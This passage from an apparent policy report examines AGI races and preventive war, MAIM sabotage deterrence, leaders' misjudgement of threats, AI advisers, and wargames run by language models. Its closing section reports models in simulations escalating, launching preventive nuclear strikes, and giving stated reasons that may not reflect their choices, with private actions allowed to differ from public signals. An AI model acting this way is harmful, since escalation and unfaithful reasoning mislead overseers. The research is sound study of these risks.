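No state has had AGI, so these judgements rest on reasoning and analogies with older technologies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It identifies only three conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war: its adversaries do not understand what is at stake, it can keep the project secret, or its adversaries believe they can win the race. Such a large project probably could not be kept secret. The last condition suggests that states in a close race are more likely to increase spending than to attack, because each can hope to win by investing more.

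### Would AGI remove the threat of nuclear retaliation?

In the example, nuclear retaliation removes the motive for a preventive attack only if the attacker cannot escape it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays that RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how dangerous the AGI race is. In one essay, Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states would remain vulnerable to each other even if one had AGI.

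To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop practically all of them from reaching their targets. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. This would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the attacker had to destroy 100 weapons and each attempt had an independent 99% chance of success, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

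Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. A state that feared its opponent's missile shield could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the opponent's cities. Concern about US missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and would still do so if AGI made the invader's economy several times larger.

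Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or land that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. By the same reasoning, a state without nuclear weapons might see a rival's AGI as a reason to acquire them.

Fearon expects that if one side became even partially better at destroying the other's nuclear weapons, the threatened state would make its forces harder to find and destroy, which would be expensive and might be dangerous in itself. He thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. The same fear could therefore lead to a build-up in peacetime and a pre-emptive attack in a crisis.

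Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another of the essays that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one. In the example, suppose that the whole cost of 6 comes from nuclear retaliation, and that the declining state's leaders wrongly think a surprise attack has an even chance of preventing that retaliation. They would then put the expected cost at 3 and the value of fighting at 3.6, while peace might bring as little as 1. They also don't have to be sure that the rival will pull ahead. When war costs 1, a probability of just over 13% is enough to make fighting worthwhile.

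Mueller's point about what leaders may think is compatible with Fearon's about what AGI could do. If Fearon is right about the technology, governments can reduce the danger by explaining it accurately. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure, but notes that AI companies seeking investment have strong incentives to oversell it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to develop it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. However, the participants brought their own beliefs to the exercises, and those who already favoured forceful policies may also have been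 more inclined to believe in such an advantage.

Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet seems to fear a sudden defeat. US officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the most capable model.

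*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) offers a less comforting explanation for this calm. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war but may also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Their attitude could change quickly if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. Clark warns that advisers who teach leaders how powerful AI may become could also give them a reason to attack.

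### Threatening sabotage to prevent a monopoly

A state could sabotage a rival's AI project without starting an all-out war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Mazarr quotes an argument that states can deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. If one state builds superintelligence, other states are in danger from the system if the state loses control of it, and from the state itself if it keeps control. They will therefore disable any project that threatens to give one state a monopoly, by methods ranging from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging the infrastructure. Every government knows this, so none should dare to try.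 The threat of sabotage is part of a broader strategy that also includes keeping advanced chips out of dangerous hands and staying competitive in AI.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to the proposal, and Mazarr later summarised their objections. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, and there is no obvious threshold at which to launch one. The threat of attack might even encourage a state to develop AI faster, in the hope that superintelligence would let it prevent an attack. Each side would also grow more suspicious of the other, and a misreading could start a war.

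Mazarr also rejects the analogy with the Cold War. Deterrence then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, so there was no gain in striking first. Under MAIM, each state must be able to disable its rival's AI, and one that waits may lose its chance to do so.

One point in the proposal's favour is that a threat to spoil a training run may be easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, because carrying it out need not kill anyone. Mueller notes that a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI sector if its rival's suffered more.

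Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on how long it delays the shift in the balance of power. In the example, the declining state's share drops by 0.3 a year once the balance has shifted. An attack that delayed the shift by two years would be worth 0.6, so it would be worthwhile only if the state expected to lose less than that by attacking, including through retaliation. A cyberattack that looked like an accident might meet that condition, but a missile campaign almost certainly would not.

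Mueller likewise thinks that large wars are the easiest to deter and that small, deniable attacks are the hardest. The possible methods he lists include sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers, and most of them resemble actions that states took or considered against nuclear weapons programmes. A government may try an attack that is unlikely to succeed if the attempt takes little effort and carries little risk. A small attack can grow into a war if the victim finds out who was responsible.

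Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the US-Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do it. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when it includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The ability to sabotage may therefore lead to sabotage instead of mutual restraint, although this result depends on the payoffs Root assigns to each outcome.

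### Long uncertainty or rapid change

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do. Kreps compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertain period would be shorter if development were quick and visible enough for others to follow. As an adviser, AGI could then help governments predict how their rivals would interpret a move.

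Miles Brundage, by contrast, blames the speed of the race. Companies and governments cut corners on safety and security because being first is valuable. The strategic situation can also change within weeks or months, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had years to adapt to nuclear weapons. If a state believed that its rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it might feel compelled to attack on incomplete information. Brundage calls this "preemptive war", but an attack to stop a future capability is preventive in the sense used here.

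In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Both could be right about the mechanism they describe. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years and carries a 2% risk of a misjudged attack each year, for a total risk of about 33%. A fast race lasting three years would be safer overall at a yearly risk of 10% (27% in total), but more dangerous at 15% (39% in total). Nobody knows the real figures. The disagreement therefore depends on whether speed raises the yearly risk by more than it shortens the period of risk.

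Kreps's case also depends on openness, but she acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Mueller doubts that AGI would help much in predicting decisions to go to war, because such decisions have so many causes. If Mueller is right, a fast race would bring its dangers without the better forecasts that Kreps expects.

### Protecting AI projects and the forces that could retaliate

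A government that fears an attack on its own AI can spend money to make that attack less likely. Mueller describes three approaches: making an attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to punish it, and giving the rival reasons to prefer peace.

Options for protection include air defences, hidden or hardened data centres, and spare capacity spread over many sites, possibly including some in allied countries. A reinforced building threatens nobody. The main disadvantage of these measures is that the government and companies must pay for them in advance, and duplicate or remote facilities may slow AI development. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so a data centre's strong walls achieve little if its power supply is exposed. Private companies may resist these measures if they do not see the danger.

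In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that a state can fear for its AI infrastructure without holding any view on superintelligence, since Iran was not trying to stop AGI.

Retaliatory forces may be a cheaper deterrent for a country that already has them, as the United States and China do. They work best against large, obvious attacks. A government is unlikely to launch missiles over a corrupted dataset, particularly if it cannot prove who corrupted it. Mueller therefore also favours spending on the ability to identify attackers. More missiles and bombers could also alarm the rival and create a security dilemma.

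Hardening could also provoke an attack. MAIM works only if each side's AI remains vulnerable, so its supporters might see a move to underground data centres as preparation for a monopoly. A rival that expected to soon lose the ability to interfere might attack before the work was finished. Mueller makes the general point that a state cannot make its AI as safe as possible and also reassure its rival by leaving it exposed.

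Several RAND researchers recommend making AI development more resilient to attack. Clark quotes advice from Burdette and Demelash to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few sites. Mazarr combines similar measures with a formal commitment by the US and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one state complete dominance. If it emerged suddenly instead, the commitment would be hardest to keep when one state was about to gain that dominance, which is also when it would matter most.

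In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, they add that treating AGI as a winner-takes-all contest makes governments less predictable and encourages exaggerated fears.

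Rideout would give a government less reason to attack a rival, because a government that expects to survive its rival's success with AI does not have to prevent that success by force. But it would also give the government a reason to spend on countering the rival's new weapons, and the rival may find it hard to tell this programme from preparations for an attack. The strategy could therefore reduce the danger of preventive war while still contributing to a build-up on both sides.

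### Racing and holding back

Governments can also respond to a rival's AI by speeding up their own. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. In the model, exactly one country will build AGI, and neither knows the other's choice in advance.

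Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 10 and being second 4, and that the countries have equal chances if they choose the same pace. A country that speeds up alone gets there first 80% of the time. If the first AGI is built in haste, the expected harm to each country is 2. If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 7. If one speeds up alone, it can expect 7.2 and the other 3.6. Each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up and each can expect 5.

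If the expected harm rises to 3, speeding up alone yields only 6.4, so neither country gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But a country that expects the other to speed up still does better by speeding up too, which yields 4 instead of 2.8. The race is now a Stag Hunt, and its outcome depends on trust. This fits Abraham and colleagues' main result, that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of speeding up outweigh the advantage of being first, although countries may still race. The model assumes that both countries have the same beliefs about the risks, so it leaves out the disagreements that make real races hard to stop.

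Inspections might provide the missing trust, but in another of the 2025 essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart that inspectors would need to see valuable secrets to do so. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on hardware or safety rules that would make military systems recognisable.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds that a government cannot prove that it is complying with an agreement unless it knows what its own AI companies are doing. In its model, inspection also does less to deter cheating when AGI seems close. If cheating brings a gain of 3 and the other side can impose a penalty of 1 a year, the penalty outweighs the gain only when more than three years remain before AGI. With less time left, only consequences that continued once AGI existed could deter a state. An agreement would therefore be weakest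 when states most feared a sudden shift in power.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) also examines these choices, using human players in a new game called Breakwater. The game explores when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. Such a game can reveal paths to conflict that a two-choice model leaves out, but it cannot measure how often real leaders would take them.

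## How leaders and their staffs misjudge threats

Governments misread their rivals long before AI existed. To be useful, an AI adviser only has to judge threats better than the leaders, diplomats and intelligence services who do the job now. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have studied how well those people do it.

### Two opposite mistakes

*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two ways that misjudging a rival's intentions can lead to war. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight. Its opponents may encourage this mistake by underestimating its hostility and offering compromises that look like weakness. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats to prevent a war. These threats confirm the other's fears.

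The Second World War is the usual example of the deterrence model, and the First World War is the usual example of the spiral model. Jervis doubts that either war fits. Britain and France misread Hitler, but Jervis thinks war would have come even if both sides had understood each other, because neither would have made the concessions that peace required. Before 1914, governments may have judged each other's intentions fairly accurately.

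The two models call for opposite policies. A government should show strength to an aggressor and reassure a frightened rival. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, sometimes both threats and concessions work and sometimes neither does, but often one works while the other makes things worse. Arming as a precaution is therefore not always safe. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should build up its forces if it was unsure about Soviet intentions, because the worst outcome would be wasted money. But in the spiral model, the build-up also frightens the rival into arming.

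The same evidence can fit both models. If a government buys missiles and its neighbour then doubles its drone force, the neighbour may be preparing to attack, or it may be afraid of the missiles. Jervis argues that people who disagree about the models mostly disagree about what a particular state wants, not about how states behave in general.

Even a visible cycle of threats doesn't settle whether the threats created a conflict or revealed one that already existed. Conflict between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s and ended with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thinks the threats in this apparent spiral revealed a real conflict more than they created one. Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, which the United States would rather fight than accept. Historians have had a similar argument about the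 Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France drifted into it from an insignificant dispute, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start.

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never explained what a spiral consists of. One of Van Evera's three types comes from the security dilemma and involves states that know their defences threaten others. This type can occur without misjudgement, so better advice about the rival's intentions might not stop it.

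Human judgement is also hard to score from history. If an adviser gives a 90% chance that a neighbour will stay peaceful and the neighbour attacks, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Checking it would take many similar cases, and a state's intentions may remain unclear even after the archives open. People can also be right by luck. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, saw soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm to overturn the existing order, but Jervis isn't sure that Vansittart reasoned better than the officials who disagreed. Scholars study wars more than peace, so famous failures are a poor guide to how often governments misjudge threats.

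### Do human errors favour hawks?

Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. As US troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene in self-defence, because he believed the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. Threats also attract more attention than restraint, since a new weapon is more likely to make news than a decision not to build one.

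Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, use psychology to reach a similar conclusion. They imagine a leader advised by a hawk, who distrusts the rival and favours force, and a dove, who favours trust and compromise. They argue that common errors of judgement make the hawk more persuasive than he should be.

One such error is overconfidence. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. Entrepreneurs typically gave their new businesses at least an 80% chance of success, but only about one in three succeeded. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues tested for overconfidence in a wargame. Players ranked themselves against the others beforehand, then chose in each of six rounds whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident,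 although the effect was statistically significant only among men.

Another error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew that the writer had been told which side to take, they thought the essay reflected the writer's real views. A leader who makes this error will treat a rival's arms purchases as proof of aggressive aims. If the leader already distrusts the rival, he or she will think that circumstances forced it to make any concessions. Thinking more about the rival's motives may not correct the error. In a computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the others' motives became more suspicious of them.

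People also take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Suppose a government has lost 100 square kilometres of land. It can accept the loss or launch an offensive with a one-in-three chance of recovering everything and a two-in-three chance of raising the loss to 200. The average loss with the offensive would be 133 square kilometres, but many people would be tempted to try it.

The argument has limits, several of which Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge. Most of their evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, and nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. Optimism can also favour peace, when leaders expect too much from negotiations. In the 1930s, more suspicion of Hitler would have been justified. In *Willing to War*, Renshon told Hodder (2007) that biases are not the main reason governments go to war, since beliefs, values and material constraints also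 matter a great deal.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Some were predictions, such as the chance that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, accepting claims that turned out to be untrue. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the bias appeared among civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and non-Americans.

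An AI adviser may therefore not need to be very good at judging its own uncertainty to do better than officials. But two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, so the fair comparison is with trained officials. Other errors may be harder to correct. Renshon mentions an experiment in which people who learned about the tendency to blame behavior on character rather than circumstances became more prone to it.

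Governments mostly make such decisions in groups, which might correct individual errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large group experiments. They studied risk-taking after losses, the tendency to see harm as deliberate, and the tendency to reject a proposal because an opponent made it. The groups differed in whether they had a hierarchy and in how diverse their members were.

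In online experiments, groups were just as biased as individuals. How the groups were structured made little difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer said in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) that groups may even take more risks than individuals when they are losing. The groups in the experiments lacked the expert staffs and secret files of a real cabinet, but the results suggest that adding advisers, including AI ones, does little good if they share the existing advisers' biases.

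McDermott (2026) argues that nuclear deterrence is more likely to fail when human biases combine with fast-changing technology and a growing number of regimes dominated by one leader. If Kertzer and colleagues are right, replacing such a leader with a committee would not remove the biases. It might still help in other ways, for example if members could veto an attack or report bad news without fear.

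### Personal impressions and weapon counts

Leaders and their intelligence services also disagree about which evidence matters. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) covers British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

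Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how governments judge a rival's intentions. The first is that they look at its military strength. The second is that they look at actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, because these are harder to fake than words. The third, which fitted best, is that different people select different evidence depending on their beliefs and their jobs.

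Leaders relied heavily on their impressions from personal meetings, including the other leader's tone and mood. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same Soviet concessions and did not change his mind. Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers drew conclusions from Hitler's private assurances.

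Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff used the pace of German rearmament to estimate that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, estimating future Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet aims and then inferring Soviet aims from those estimates.

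The study doesn't test whether leaders or intelligence services judged intentions better, and all three cases involve democracies assessing dictatorships. But it suggests that a leader who has met a rival may overrule an AI adviser. An adviser that works from documents and data has much the same evidence as an intelligence service, and American leaders didn't appear to use the main intelligence estimates to judge Soviet intentions in either Cold War case. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of intelligence, recalled that he had to allow for the possibility that Carter understood the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better after meeting him.

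### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States badly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which showed that it had a rocket powerful enough to reach America. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

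By 1960 the estimates were lower but still far apart. For mid-1961, the US Army and Navy projected about 50 Soviet missiles, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large American missile programme. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers for its first intercontinental missile.

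Kennedy sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes soon after taking office, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. This is strong evidence that poor estimates contributed to the build-up, but they were not the only cause. The government kept building after it knew the missile gap did not exist, partly as insurance against a later Soviet expansion and partly because the Air Force wanted even more missiles.

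Better reasoning could have corrected only part of the error. A well-calibrated adviser in 1958 might have warned that the figure of 500 was little more than a guess about what Soviet factories could produce. The adviser could not have known that the true number would be about four, because the evidence did not exist until satellites collected it.

### RYaN and the computer that measured Soviet weakness

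The Soviet Union built a computer system to help warn its leaders of a nuclear attack. In 1981 the KGB (its main intelligence service) and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in Western capitals had to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government buildings or unusual blood drives. By 1984 the KGB had listed 292 such signs.

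The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the computer model in a 1990 report, released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials reportedly considered 60% safe and 40% dangerously low, and by 1984 the score had reportedly dropped to 45%. The programme therefore covered both reasons for striking first, because its indicators were meant to reveal an imminent attack and a falling score suggested that the Soviet Union's position would get worse if it waited.

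RYaN took up a lot of officers' time and produced alarming reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported worrying signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called the programme a waste of time. A computer that adds up such reports can make them look more objective without making them more accurate.

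In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, but the Advisory Board later concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles argues that RYaN was still unfinished in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise. No known published Soviet document shows that the model's score led to the alert.

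### Would better advice prevent wars and waste?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI advisers could greatly improve government, including how it handles foreign affairs and judges the intentions of other states. On many such questions, he says, the most reasonable view might be a probability of 70%, but people with an agenda talk as if it were 100% or 0%. He thinks an adviser without that bias would improve many decisions, even if it was often uncertain.

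Shulman suggests rewarding models for accurate forecasts. A developer could take a model trained on text up to a certain date and ask it to predict what happened next. But there is only one history. A model that learns from the 2008 recession also learns something about unemployment in the same period, so its forecasts of unemployment are no longer a fair test. The problem is worse for an adviser on war, because major wars are rarer than recessions.

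Shulman thinks trust may be the critical requirement. Leaders would need systems that their own allies had built or checked. Competing parties or countries could each train a model for accuracy and examine its internal workings for what it represents as true. If the models all gave the same answer, that would be persuasive, as it is when scientists of different religions agree about the age of the dinosaurs.

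Shulman's most detailed example is the COVID-19 pandemic, but the argument also applies to war. Kahneman and Renshon expect fewer wars if leaders judge their chances realistically, which fits Fearon's point that two overoptimistic governments may find no deal acceptable to both. An accurate adviser to one side may be enough to prevent this. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, their minimum demands add up to 1.1. If one side corrects its estimate to 50%, the total falls to 0.95, which leaves room for a deal.

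But accurate advice can also rule out a deal that both sides would have accepted. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning and would accept 0.4. One side's AI adviser then finds a flaw in the other's air defences, which raises the first side's real chance of winning to 75%. It now demands at least 0.65 while its rival still demands 0.4, so no split satisfies both. It can't explain why it wants more, because the rival would repair the flaw. Advice would reliably prevent such wars only if both sides had it and were willing to share what it was based on.

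Rivals also have reason to corrupt the evidence. Jervis cites a historian's view that even the most anti-Russian ministers in Benjamin Disraeli's government would have been reassured if they could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the Russians had known the British were reading the telegrams, they could have put false messages in them, so the British could not have trusted what they read. An AI adviser that reads everything a rival publishes or leaks faces the same problem. Its reading would have included Khrushchev's boasts about missiles, for example. Secret access can still help, and Jervis suggests Soviet spies may have done some good if they convinced Moscow that American motives were defensive.

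Some governments go to war with a fairly accurate view of their chances. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan's leaders attacked anyway, because their military position was getting worse and victory would give them influence over their neighbours. A better forecast might not have changed their decision.

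An adviser that corrects an aggressive ruler's mistakes may prevent a war by showing how costly it will be, or make war more likely by showing how to win quickly. Jervis thinks that the leaders of 1914 would have made concessions if they had known that the war would last four years. But he thinks that Hitler would have been more dangerous if he had understood his opponents, since he might have found ways to fight on better terms.

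Good advice can also call for more arms. If the British Chiefs of Staff had known in April 1938 that war was less than 18 months away, they would have had a strong case for rearming faster. Jervis argues that Britain and France would have fought much earlier if they had understood Hitler, and might have won quickly. Lower military spending is therefore a poor test of whether an adviser is good.

AI advisers may also have human biases, because language models learn from human writing about strategy, including memoirs by overconfident leaders and histories that cover wars more than disputes that ended quietly. Training models to forecast accurately could correct some of this, if there are enough cases to learn from. Researchers can test whether the biases carry over by giving people and models the same problem.

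Even an unbiased AI adviser would be of little use to a government that wanted something other than accurate assessments. Shulman worries that authoritarian rulers might use AI to increase loyalty and end up believing their own propaganda. RYaN's officers showed a simpler version of this fault when they reported what headquarters wanted to hear. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, could also make a biased AI adviser more harmful than a biased official.

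Since governments can't be certain about their rivals, Jervis recommends policies that won't fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. These would combine enough strength to deter an aggressor with enough reassurance to calm a frightened rival. An AI adviser could help, even without knowing what the rival intends, by working out how each proposed arms purchase or threat would turn out if the rival were aggressive and if it were frightened.

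## Simulated crises in which language models lead states

Researchers can put a language model in charge of an invented country, run the same crisis ten times, then change one condition and run it again. They can't do this with a real crisis, for example by rerunning July 1914 with better-informed ministers. In these wargames, the models make every decision themselves. An AI adviser has less power, because a leader can reject its advice, but a model that keeps arming or attacking in a game might recommend the same to a government.

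### Eight invented nations that kept arming

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated 14 days of relations between eight invented nations. In each run, one model played all eight. The researchers tested five models that are now several generations old: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training on human feedback.

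Besides sending messages, each nation could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then wrote an account of the consequences, which every nation received the next day. Some nations were content with the existing order and others were not. Orange, for example, was willing to use force to regain its historic borders. The simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the researchers ran each version ten times with each model.

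The program kept a number called "military capacity" for each nation. The action "increase military capacities" added 1 to it and cost the nation 0.1% of its GDP. Military disarmament subtracted 1, but added 1 each to the nation's political stability and "soft power" (diplomatic standing). Average military capacity rose for every model in every scenario. The trend stayed much the same when the researchers changed the instructions, for example by leaving out the nations' goals or saying that no real lives were at stake. The researchers suspect that the models equated more arms with more security.

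This simulation bears most directly on military build-up, but arming in it cost almost nothing. A single trade agreement raised GDP by 2%, enough to pay for about 20 increases in military capacity, so the cost that limits arming in the contest model would rarely have stopped these nations.

The models also had little evidence that disarmament would benefit their nations. They received a short description of each action and, a day later, the changes that followed, but not the numbers attached to the action. In these descriptions, arming strengthened the nation's forces and had no stated drawback, while disarmament improved its reputation but could weaken deterrence. A human player given the same list might well have armed too.

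Military capacity could rise without more weapons, because signing a defence agreement also added 1 to it. The averages can't show whether the nations armed in response to each other, as they would in a security dilemma. A researcher could test this by forcing one nation to disarm and seeing whether its neighbours then armed less.

Rivera and colleagues also scored every action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. Arming, forming an alliance and sharing intelligence each scored 4. In the version with no initial incident, Claude 2.0 averaged 4.8 points per nation per day, which could come from little more than one of these three actions a day. GPT-3.5 averaged 21, and its score rose from 10 on the first day to 26 on the last.

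GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. In one run, GPT-3.5, playing Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple because Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. The attack was preventive, since Purple had shown no sign that it was about to strike.

GPT-4-Base was far more violent, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." When prompted for its private reasoning on another turn, it generated the opening text of *Star Wars*, then started peace negotiations. The researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

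### Two nuclear powers and three newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set newer models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) against each other in a simulated nuclear crisis. They led two fictional powers, Alpha and Beta, inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but 16 army divisions to Beta's 140. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

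On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only afterwards, together with the other's action. A signal could therefore build or damage a reputation, but it could not deter a move on the same turn.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead ended the game. The lowest nuclear-level action was announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. When a model chose an action at or above that level, the program sometimes replaced it with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Only the model whose action had been replaced was told that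 the change was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The 95% may be slightly too high, because it counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale, including threats to destroy cities, which involve no explosion.

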